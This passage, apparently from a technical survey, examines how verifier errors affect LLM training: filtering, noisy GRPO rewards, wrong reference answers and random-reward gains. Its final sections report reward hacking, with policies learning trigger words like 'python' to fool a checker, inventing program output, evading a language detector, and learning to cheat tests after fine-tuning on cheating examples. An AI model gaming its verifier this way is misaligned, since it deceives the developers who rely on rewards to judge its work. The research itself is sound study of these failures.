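As with GRPO, a wrong rejection can make the model less likely to produce a good response, instead of just leaving that response out of the training data. In the audit example from the previous section, 69% of accepted responses and 3% of rejected ones were right. If the developer paired accepted responses with rejected ones at random, about 67% of pairs would rank a right response above a wrong one, about 30% would compare two wrong responses, and fewer than 1% would rank a wrong response above a right one. Pairs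 of two wrong responses may still teach the model something useful, but they can also teach it to produce whatever made the verifier accept one of them.

A pair is also more useful if its two responses differ mainly in whether they follow the constraint. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning*, Li and colleagues create such pairs by changing one constraint at a time. For example, the original prompt might ask for under 100 words and the changed prompt for 80 to 120. The table shows how three responses fare with each prompt.

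| Response length | Under 100 words | 80 to 120 words |
|---|---|---|
| 60 words | Accepted | Rejected |
| 90 words | Accepted | Accepted |
| 110 words | Rejected | Accepted |

For the original prompt, the 60-word and 90-word responses are good examples, and each is paired with the 110-word response as the bad example. For the changed prompt, the 90-word and 110-word responses are good examples, and each is paired with the 60-word response as the bad example. Because the 110-word response is bad for one prompt and good for the other, the model can't succeed by always preferring shorter text. The researchers also change constraints so that one range contains the other, or so that no response can satisfy both.

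They compared this method with simpler ones by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 12,000 examples. Each score is the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint. FollowBench includes constraints that code can't check.

| Source of the pairs | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 26.5% | 50.9% |
| Plain rejection sampling | 75.7% | 24.8% | 46.2% |
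| AutoIF | 74.1% | 31.3% | 52.5% |
| Changed constraints | 82.2% | 34.9% | 57.5% |

Plain pairs made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. The last row comes from training on prompts from IFBench's training set, so the gains on the other two benchmarks are better evidence that the skill carries over. The IFEval test used only 108 held-out prompts, so differences of a few points there are unreliable.

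### When an imperfect filter is good enough

Training on text from other models can make each new model worse than the last, a decline called *model collapse*. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out how good a filter has to be to prevent this in a simple case. Each example has one of two labels, and the generating model mislabels it with probability p. The filter keeps a share φ of the correctly labeled examples and a share ψ of the mislabeled ones, so φ is its TPR and ψ is its FPR.

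After filtering, the share of right labels is proportional to (1 − p)φ and the share of wrong labels to pψ. With unlimited data, a new model trained on these examples learns whichever label is more common. It gets everything right if (1 − p)φ is larger than pψ, which is the same as saying that p is below

p* = φ / (φ + ψ) = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If p is above p*, the new model gets everything wrong. In other words, the filter works as long as more than half of what it keeps is right. The table gives p* for several verifiers, including the LLM judge from the MATH-500 tests that Gupta and Joshi cite.

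| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| LLM judge on MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Verifier from the audit example | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Very strict verifier | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The audited verifier would therefore be good enough for the earlier pool with 80% wrong responses, but not for the one with 98%. The strict verifier has a much lower J but can be used on data with more errors, because p* depends on the ratio of the two rates and J on their difference. A developer who can easily generate more responses may prefer the strict verifier for filtering, although it could remove more of the unusual answers.

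The threshold is less sharp in real training sets. They are finite, and a math question has many possible wrong answers, so scattered mistakes may do less damage than the theory implies. But the theory also assumes that the filter treats all right labels alike and all wrong labels alike. If a verifier repeatedly accepts the same mistake on one type of question, wrong examples of that type could outnumber right ones even when most of the training set is correct.

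Feng and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). Its first answer was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidate answers, at least one was within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most likely was within 1% in only 19.2%. The model could therefore produce good training data but couldn't use its own confidence to identify it.

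The second task was to summarise news articles with the model Llama 2. In both tasks, training on unfiltered outputs produced a model worse than the one that had generated them, even with more data. Training on outputs selected by some imperfect filters produced a better model than the generator. But a stronger model wasn't always a better filter. Selecting summaries with the newer Llama 3 worked less well than with Llama 2.

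### What filtering buys in practice

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for math, code and science, some of which tested answer filters. In each experiment, they built a set of 31,600 examples in a different way, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model and measured its average score on eight benchmarks. An earlier version of the dataset had dropped responses with wrong answers, but none of the filters they tested, including checks by a language model and agreement among several answers, improved the results significantly.

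Other choices mattered more than filtering. The results improved considerably when the dataset was enlarged by generating 16 responses per question, and when QwQ-32B wrote the responses instead of DeepSeek-R1, even though QwQ-32B scored lower on the benchmarks itself. The null result for filtering applies to fine-tuning on responses from strong models, which may contain useful reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. Filtering may still help when most responses are bad.

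Gureja and colleagues found a benefit from better solutions when the problems stayed the same. For each of 41,000 programming problems, they collected one solution that did well on the tests and one that did badly, and fine-tuned a model on each set. The model trained on the good solutions scored 3 points higher. This comparison is more extreme than ordinary filtering, because the good solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the bad ones only 5%.

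The same study suggests why a filter's benefit can disappear in practice. In another comparison, models trained on more hard problems scored 6 points higher than models trained on more easy ones, even though the researchers accepted solutions that passed only 60% of their tests. A strict filter that improves the solutions but removes hard problems could therefore reduce performance overall. Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of the tests generally worked better than requiring all of them. With the weakest tests, however, lowering the threshold to 70% lowered the score by half a point because it let in more bad solutions.

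Wu and colleagues compared training agents on all attempts with training them only on those that passed. The harder tasks required the agent to use code from a second project. Before training, the model scored 46.2%.

| Training data | Examples | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, all attempts | 35,100 | 56.0% |
| Easier tasks, passing attempts | 25,400 | 56.4% |
| Harder tasks, all attempts | 7,100 | 53.2% |
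| Harder tasks, passing attempts | 3,500 | 55.4% |

Training on unfiltered data produced most of the improvement over the starting model. On the harder tasks, where about half the attempts failed, filtering added 2.2 points, but scores varied by more than 2 points between runs of the same model. Filtering more clearly reduced the compute needed for training, since the filtered sets gave results at least as good with fewer examples.

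### Right answers from reasoning that does harm

Hard questions often have no accepted response. For these, some developers show the model the reference answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads to it, an approach that comes from a 2022 method called STaR. The resulting responses pass the verifier because they end in the right answer, but *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that training on them can make a model much worse.

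Qwen3-8B generated responses to the same 935 math problems under two conditions. In one, the prompt contained only the problem. In the other, the prompt also contained the answer, and the model had to write reasoning that reached it. Only correct responses were kept in both conditions, and Qwen3-8B was then fine-tuned on each set.

| Test | Trained without seeing answers | Trained after seeing answers |
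|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with programming problems, showing the model a reference program instead of an answer. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning, so training on its own ordinary solutions neither helped nor hurt. Scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks did not clearly differ between the conditions, perhaps because those questions need little step-by-step reasoning.

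Models that see the answer tend to state it early and then justify it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of these responses, compared with 27% of ordinary ones. The model fine-tuned on these responses learned to do the same, even though it wasn't shown the answer. It also failed to finish within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model.

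To test whether the early answers caused the harm, the researchers trained one model only on responses that stated the answer early and another on the rest. The first scored 64.2% on MATH-500 and the second 86.2%. When they deleted only the line that first gave the answer from each early response and trained again, the score rose to 88.8%. Length doesn't explain the result, since a model trained on ordinary responses cut to the same length scored 95.0%.

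The harm also depends on the model. Across eight models, the drop on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was larger for models that stated the answer early more often once they could see it. A developer can measure this tendency on a small sample before training.

Developers usually show the model the answer only for questions it failed to solve. Lee and colleagues tested this too, by adding the resulting responses to a training set of ordinary correct ones. The added responses lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 95.2% to 91.2%.

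The safest option is to generate responses without showing the answer and accept that some questions will have none. If the prompt must include the answer, its wording affects the results. Telling the model to work out the solution first and state the answer only at the end led to a trained model that scored 90.7%, while telling it to use the answer only as a final check led to one that scored 93.7%. Developers can also drop responses that state the answer early, but this only partly undoes the harm of showing the answer.

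## Rewarding a model with imperfect verdicts

Fine-tuning uses a fixed set of verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses for the verifier to judge after every update, so the verifier can repeat the same mistake thousands of times during training.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

GRPO gives each response an *advantage*, calculated from the rewards of its group, the responses to the same prompt:

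advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a math problem and two are right. A perfect verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The table shows how one verifier mistake changes these numbers.

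| Verdicts | Each accepted response | Each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes (2 accepted) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One false positive (3 accepted) | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One false negative (1 accepted) | +2.65 | −0.38 |

With the false positive, training reinforces the wrong response as strongly as each right one. With the false negative, it slightly discourages one right response and reinforces the other more strongly than it would with no mistakes. The advantages of the two right responses add up to 3.46 with no mistakes, 2.58 with the false positive and 2.27 with the false negative. In this group, the false negative therefore weakens the reinforcement of right responses more, but only the false positive reinforces a wrong one.

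If the verifier rejects both right responses, every advantage is zero. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a score from a reward model. The method rescales the scores to one narrow range for rejected responses and a higher one for accepted responses, so they mainly rank responses that received the same verdict. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% when trained with the verifier alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone.

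### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Suppose a verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is right, not on its wording or the question. A right response then earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong one earns an average equal to the FPR. The difference between them is J. If a share s of the responses are right, the average reward in the group is FPR + J × s. Subtracting this average gives:

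- Right response: TPR − (FPR + J × s) = J × (1 − s)
- Wrong response: FPR − (FPR + J × s) = −J × s

With a perfect verifier, the results would be 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, which errors also change. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the factor becomes J × σ / σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation with perfect verdicts and σ̃ is the standard deviation with errors. The table uses this factor to compare the signal strength of three verifiers, all with a J of 0.80, with that of a perfect verifier, assuming large groups.

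| Verifier | 2% of responses right | 50% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only false negatives (TPR 0.80, FPR 0) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Both (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10) | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Only false positives (TPR 1, FPR 0.20) | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

False positives do far more damage than false negatives on hard questions, because most of the accepted responses are wrong. The reverse is true on easy questions.

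Real verifiers can have a low J when answers are hard to check. Tao and colleagues tested several on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built for TinyV. J is calculated here from their rates.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checker in the training library verl | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| verl's version of Math-Verify | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
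| Math-Verify | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Trained LLM judge (general-verifier) | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Same, accepting scores of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Same, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

Switching to a different checker from the same library raises J from 0.10 to 0.68. However, J is only a rough guide to how training will go, because rule-based checkers reject answers for their form, so their errors aren't random.

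### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad and colleagues extend this analysis to a whole training run. In their simplest case, the policy chooses between a good and a bad response, and p is the probability of the bad one. Each update changes p by about

−η × (J / σ̃) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign is positive except J, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, bad responses become rarer. If J is 0, nothing changes on average, and if J is below 0, bad responses take over. A lower positive J slows learning, so at J = 0.5 the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as at J = 1. Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", because the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy.

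The last factor in the formula is largest when p is one half, so the policy learns fastest from questions it gets right about half the time. The theory also predicts that when a question has several good solutions, the most common one will gradually replace the others, even with a perfect verifier.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

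| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. A J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do when few responses are right. On a question with a solve rate of 12.8%, the formula from the previous section gives a signal strength of 0.52 for the run with only false negatives and 0.23 for the run with only false positives.

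The experiment stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. The prediction also assumes small updates and no *KL penalty*, a common addition that penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the policy settles at an intermediate accuracy, where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance. Noise weakens only the effect of the rewards, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

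### How much random noise models tolerate

Several other studies flipped rewards on purpose, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Flipping a share f of the rewards makes J equal to 1 − 2f. Gupta and Joshi describe one of these studies, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which flipped all the rewards for a random share of the math questions. It used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average.

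Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) trained models on 374 Python problems and flipped the results for whole groups of responses. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models on math and flipped the rewards for individual responses, with slightly more false negatives than false positives. The table compares some of the results.

| Study | Model | J | Score without flips | Score with flips |
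|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | – | Collapsed |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% |

J poorly predicts how much accuracy a model loses. At J = 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at J = 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning, but Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 4.8%, kept almost all of its improvement at J = 0.2.

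The training setup may explain part of the large losses. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and left out *clipping*, a standard limit on how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score of a noisy run by about 6 points. Noise can also damage abilities that the training doesn't cover. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which noisy math training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

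In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, flipping up to 20% of groups lowered Qwen3-8B's score by less than one point, and flipping 30% lowered it by about two. The loss was much larger at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise because the experiment used only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model also lost reward whenever it left out the required code block. The researchers never flipped this penalty, so some of the improvement under noise comes from learning the format.

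The researchers also compared four ways of flipping 10% of the test results, each with a J of 0.8. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes.

| What the noise flips together | Qwen3-8B, final score | GLM4-9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group of responses | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
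| All of one response's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Both models did better when the noise flipped whole groups of verdicts than when it flipped verdicts separately, though some settings had only one run. Flipping every verdict in a group exactly reverses the advantages, so with 10% of groups flipped, the average update is 0.8 times the clean one (0.9 − 0.1). Separate flips instead change how the responses in a group rank against each other.

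Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong and rewards are either 0 or 1. Flipping the whole group's rewards gives every response a 1, so the advantages stay at zero and do no harm. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of flipping independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong response receives a 1. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65.

Real judges can harm training more than randomly flipped verdicts do. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.869, but one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the good outputs from the policies trained with them.

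Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments by Yan and colleagues, in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before. If half the responses in the accuracy test were right, as in Yan and colleagues' benchmark, an accuracy of 81% means a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only slow learning, so these judges' errors probably followed patterns.

### Wrong reference answers

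A wrong reference answer gives the same wrong signal every time the question comes up, while a randomly flipped verdict may not recur. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied the effect of wrong references in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using a model's own mistakes as the reference answers.

The researchers started from an existing dataset in which the reference answers were supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they checked 20 of them, eight were right, either because the question had several valid answers or because a checker had failed to match two forms of the same answer. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, and used Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge to find and remove problems whose "wrong" reference matched one. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They checked a final sample of 100 by hand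 and found no judging errors.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO on these references scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

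Applying the J analysis to each question separately helps explain the harm. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time and gives other wrong answers 30% of the time. If the reference answer is that common wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct response, so the TPR is 0. It accepts 50 of every 80 wrong responses, so the FPR is 0.625 and J is −0.625. Training then pushes the policy toward the wrong answer it already gives most often.

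The policy would earn a reward on half its responses, compared with a fifth if the reference were right. Zhu and Kang saw the same pattern, with average rewards 149% higher on the wrong references than on the correct ones. A developer watching only the reward would think training was going well. The trained model also wrote shorter responses and, given several attempts at each problem, solved fewer problems than before training.

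The titles' claims of "good enough" and "destructive" can both be right because the two studies tested different errors. Random flips partly cancel out because they differ each time, while wrong reference answers keep reinforcing the same mistakes. The results are also closer than the titles suggest. At a 10% error rate, wrong reference answers lowered scores by 1.5 points, and flipping the verdicts for whole groups lowered them by less than one point.

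At a 50% error rate, wrong references can do less harm than randomly flipped rewards. Flipping half of all rewards at random makes J 0 on every question and leaves the policy nothing to learn from, whereas if half the references are wrong, the other half still give a clean signal. Zhu and Kang tested five newer algorithms under these conditions, and all stayed within 7.3 points of GRPO with correct references.

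Human mistakes do similar damage. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries. Across five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals.

### Correcting for known error rates

The most direct remedy for noisy rewards is a better verifier, for example one that gives rejected answers a second look, as TinyV does. If that isn't possible but the error rates are known, the developer can adjust the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues use a *backward correction*:

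corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, an accepted response gets 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and a rejected one gets −0.125. A correct response earns 0.90 × 1.125 − 0.10 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.10 × 1.125 − 0.90 × 0.125 = 0. The correction makes the average reward the same as with a perfect verifier, but it can't identify the wrong verdicts.

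Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant part of the correction and leaves the signal multiplied by 1/J. This strengthens the rewards relative to the KL penalty, but it also makes updates vary more at random, especially when J is small. In ordinary GRPO, the correction has no effect by itself, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that perfect verdicts would give.

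To estimate the error rates, 20% of the training problems were set aside, and numbers in half of their correct answers were changed to make them wrong. The error rates were measured as how often a reward model accepted the wrong answers (false positives) and rejected the right ones (false negatives). The changed answers may be easier to spot than a policy's real mistakes, in which case the estimated false positive rate would be too low.

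The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO. The first two rows use random flips at known rates, and the rest use real reward models.

| Model | Source of the errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips, J = 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips, J = 0.5 | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
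| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 64.0% | 68.5% |

The correction helped in every row, but two results suggest that scores vary considerably between runs. Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7% with perfect rewards, less than the 68.5% it reached with flipped rewards and the correction. In another test, the researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B with ordinary GRPO and corrected only the rewards. According to their algebra, this should change nothing, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of bad programs, the correction added only 0.1 and 1.5 points.

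Cai and colleagues tested the backward correction and a *forward correction*, which reweights the updates and needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate this rate during training by having a small language model check about 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. In a test with added false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards.

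Both corrections assume that error rates are the same for every question. Wrong references break this assumption, because J is 1 on questions with correct references and usually negative on the others. Multiplying all rewards by the same factor can't reverse the signal on only the faulty questions. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong references, but it still didn't consistently outperform plain GRPO. For this kind of error, the developer has to find and fix the wrong references.

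### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward ignores the response, so its J is 0 and a policy shouldn't learn anything useful from it. According to Gupta and Joshi, models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

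Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits. If clipping stops a piece of text from becoming more than 20% more likely in one update, a piece with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The limit never affects a piece with a probability of 90%, because a 20% increase would take it above 100%. Random rewards can then favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and the researchers think doing this more often made it more accurate.

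Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it couldn't have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and made small, unstable gains with random ones. With inverted rewards, its performance quickly collapsed. These results match the J analysis's predictions for J values of 1, 0 and −1.

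Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, instead attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small for a policy to learn from, and they also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

Memorisation explains why the gain was large on MATH-500 and mostly absent on AIME 2025, but it doesn't easily explain gains in other model families. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute is unresolved. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since Zhu and Kang found that rewarding any boxed answer worked as well as rewarding wrong ones.

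To keep developers from being misled by such gains, Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing each new reward with a random reward and a format-only reward, on more than one model family and on benchmarks newer than the models. If a random reward does nearly as well as the verifier, the improvement is weak evidence of the quality of the verdicts.

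## Errors that a model learns to exploit

Random errors mostly slow a policy's learning, because they aren't tied to any particular kind of response. But if a verifier accepts every response that contains a certain phrase, the policy can get the reward by writing that phrase, whether or not it solves the problem.

### How a rare error spreads

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain such a phrase, called a *trigger*, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. About 8% of groups of eight responses contain the trigger at least once. In nearly all of those groups, a response with the trigger gets a higher reward than the group's average, so the update makes the trigger more likely, and it appears in more groups at the next step.

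In a simple model of this process, each update multiplies the odds of the trigger (the share of responses with it divided by the share without it) by

exp(η × (average reward with the trigger − average reward without it))

where η is the size of the update. The table shows how the share of responses with the trigger grows if η is 0.5 and the trigger always works.

| Updates | Honest attempts pass 20% of the time | Honest attempts pass 90% of the time |
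|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 36% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.7% |

The trigger spreads only if the policy sometimes produces it and it earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. Training can't reinforce a response that never appears. Honest attempts usually improve during training, so a rare trigger may never take over if the policy learns to solve the problems first.

Fine-tuning on examples that cheat can trigger cheating during later reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi cite *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples cheated the test program. Two of the six models trained on this data began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true accuracy collapsed. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models still learned to cheat, but their accuracy only stalled.

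The simple model treats each kind of response separately. In a real language model, making one response more likely also changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, take this into account. They divide responses into right ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every right response. The share of accepted responses that are wrong, q, grows whenever

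(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Each s is the direction that the model's parameters would have to move to make that group of responses more likely. The first term is positive if learning to prefer right responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right responses. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors help to reinforce themselves. If the first term is negative enough, it outweighs the second and the errors' share shrinks.

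### Errors added to an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues added errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with each kind of error, then tested them on 500 new sums. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% of sums right and OLMo 16.2%, with the same sampling settings as in training.

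| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
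| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but approaches the accuracy it would reach with a perfect checker. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level. For example, when the checker accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, it accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, which gave GRPO little training signal.

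The two trigger words had different effects because the policies learned different habits with each. Policies that learned "Certainly" put it at the start and usually went on to solve the sum correctly. Qwen still solved 90.0% of the sums when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect checker. Policies that learned "python" wrote what looked like a Python program and made up its output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, one response gave about −33.05.

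To study this difference, the researchers trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. For each trigger, they calculated the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing it. This is positive if those responses are right more often than other responses to the same question. The table shows four of the triggers.

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
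|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that usually accompany right answers led to plateaus, even when they were rare. Phrases that usually accompany wrong answers led to collapse if they were common but did little harm if they were rare. With "reason step by", which appears in the prompt, the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. With "let me verify", the policy learned to solve the sums and stopped using the phrase, probably because honest attempts were already earning high rewards before the phrase could spread.

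The researchers also tested errors that occurred only some of the time. When the trigger "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen began to collapse, then started to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the policies didn't exploit it, and training was almost as good as with the perfect checker. The second condition may explain this. A wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, so genuine attempts to solve the problem earn more once they succeed more than half the time.

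The same error can affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word did it no harm. But when the checker accepted answers close to the right one, this model collapsed for most tolerances, while the others only plateaued. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so the checker's rewards provided little incentive for improvement.

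A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better result either. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But it led to worse final policies, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided error pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

Policies can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, which at first included almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that the language detector didn't recognize as English. Both then improved at arithmetic after a long delay. A policy can only avoid false negatives if it can find an accepted way to give the right answer. If a verifier rejects every answer to a category of questions, the policy can't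 learn from them.

The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers designed the errors themselves, and a real verifier may have several errors that interact.

### A trained judge in math training

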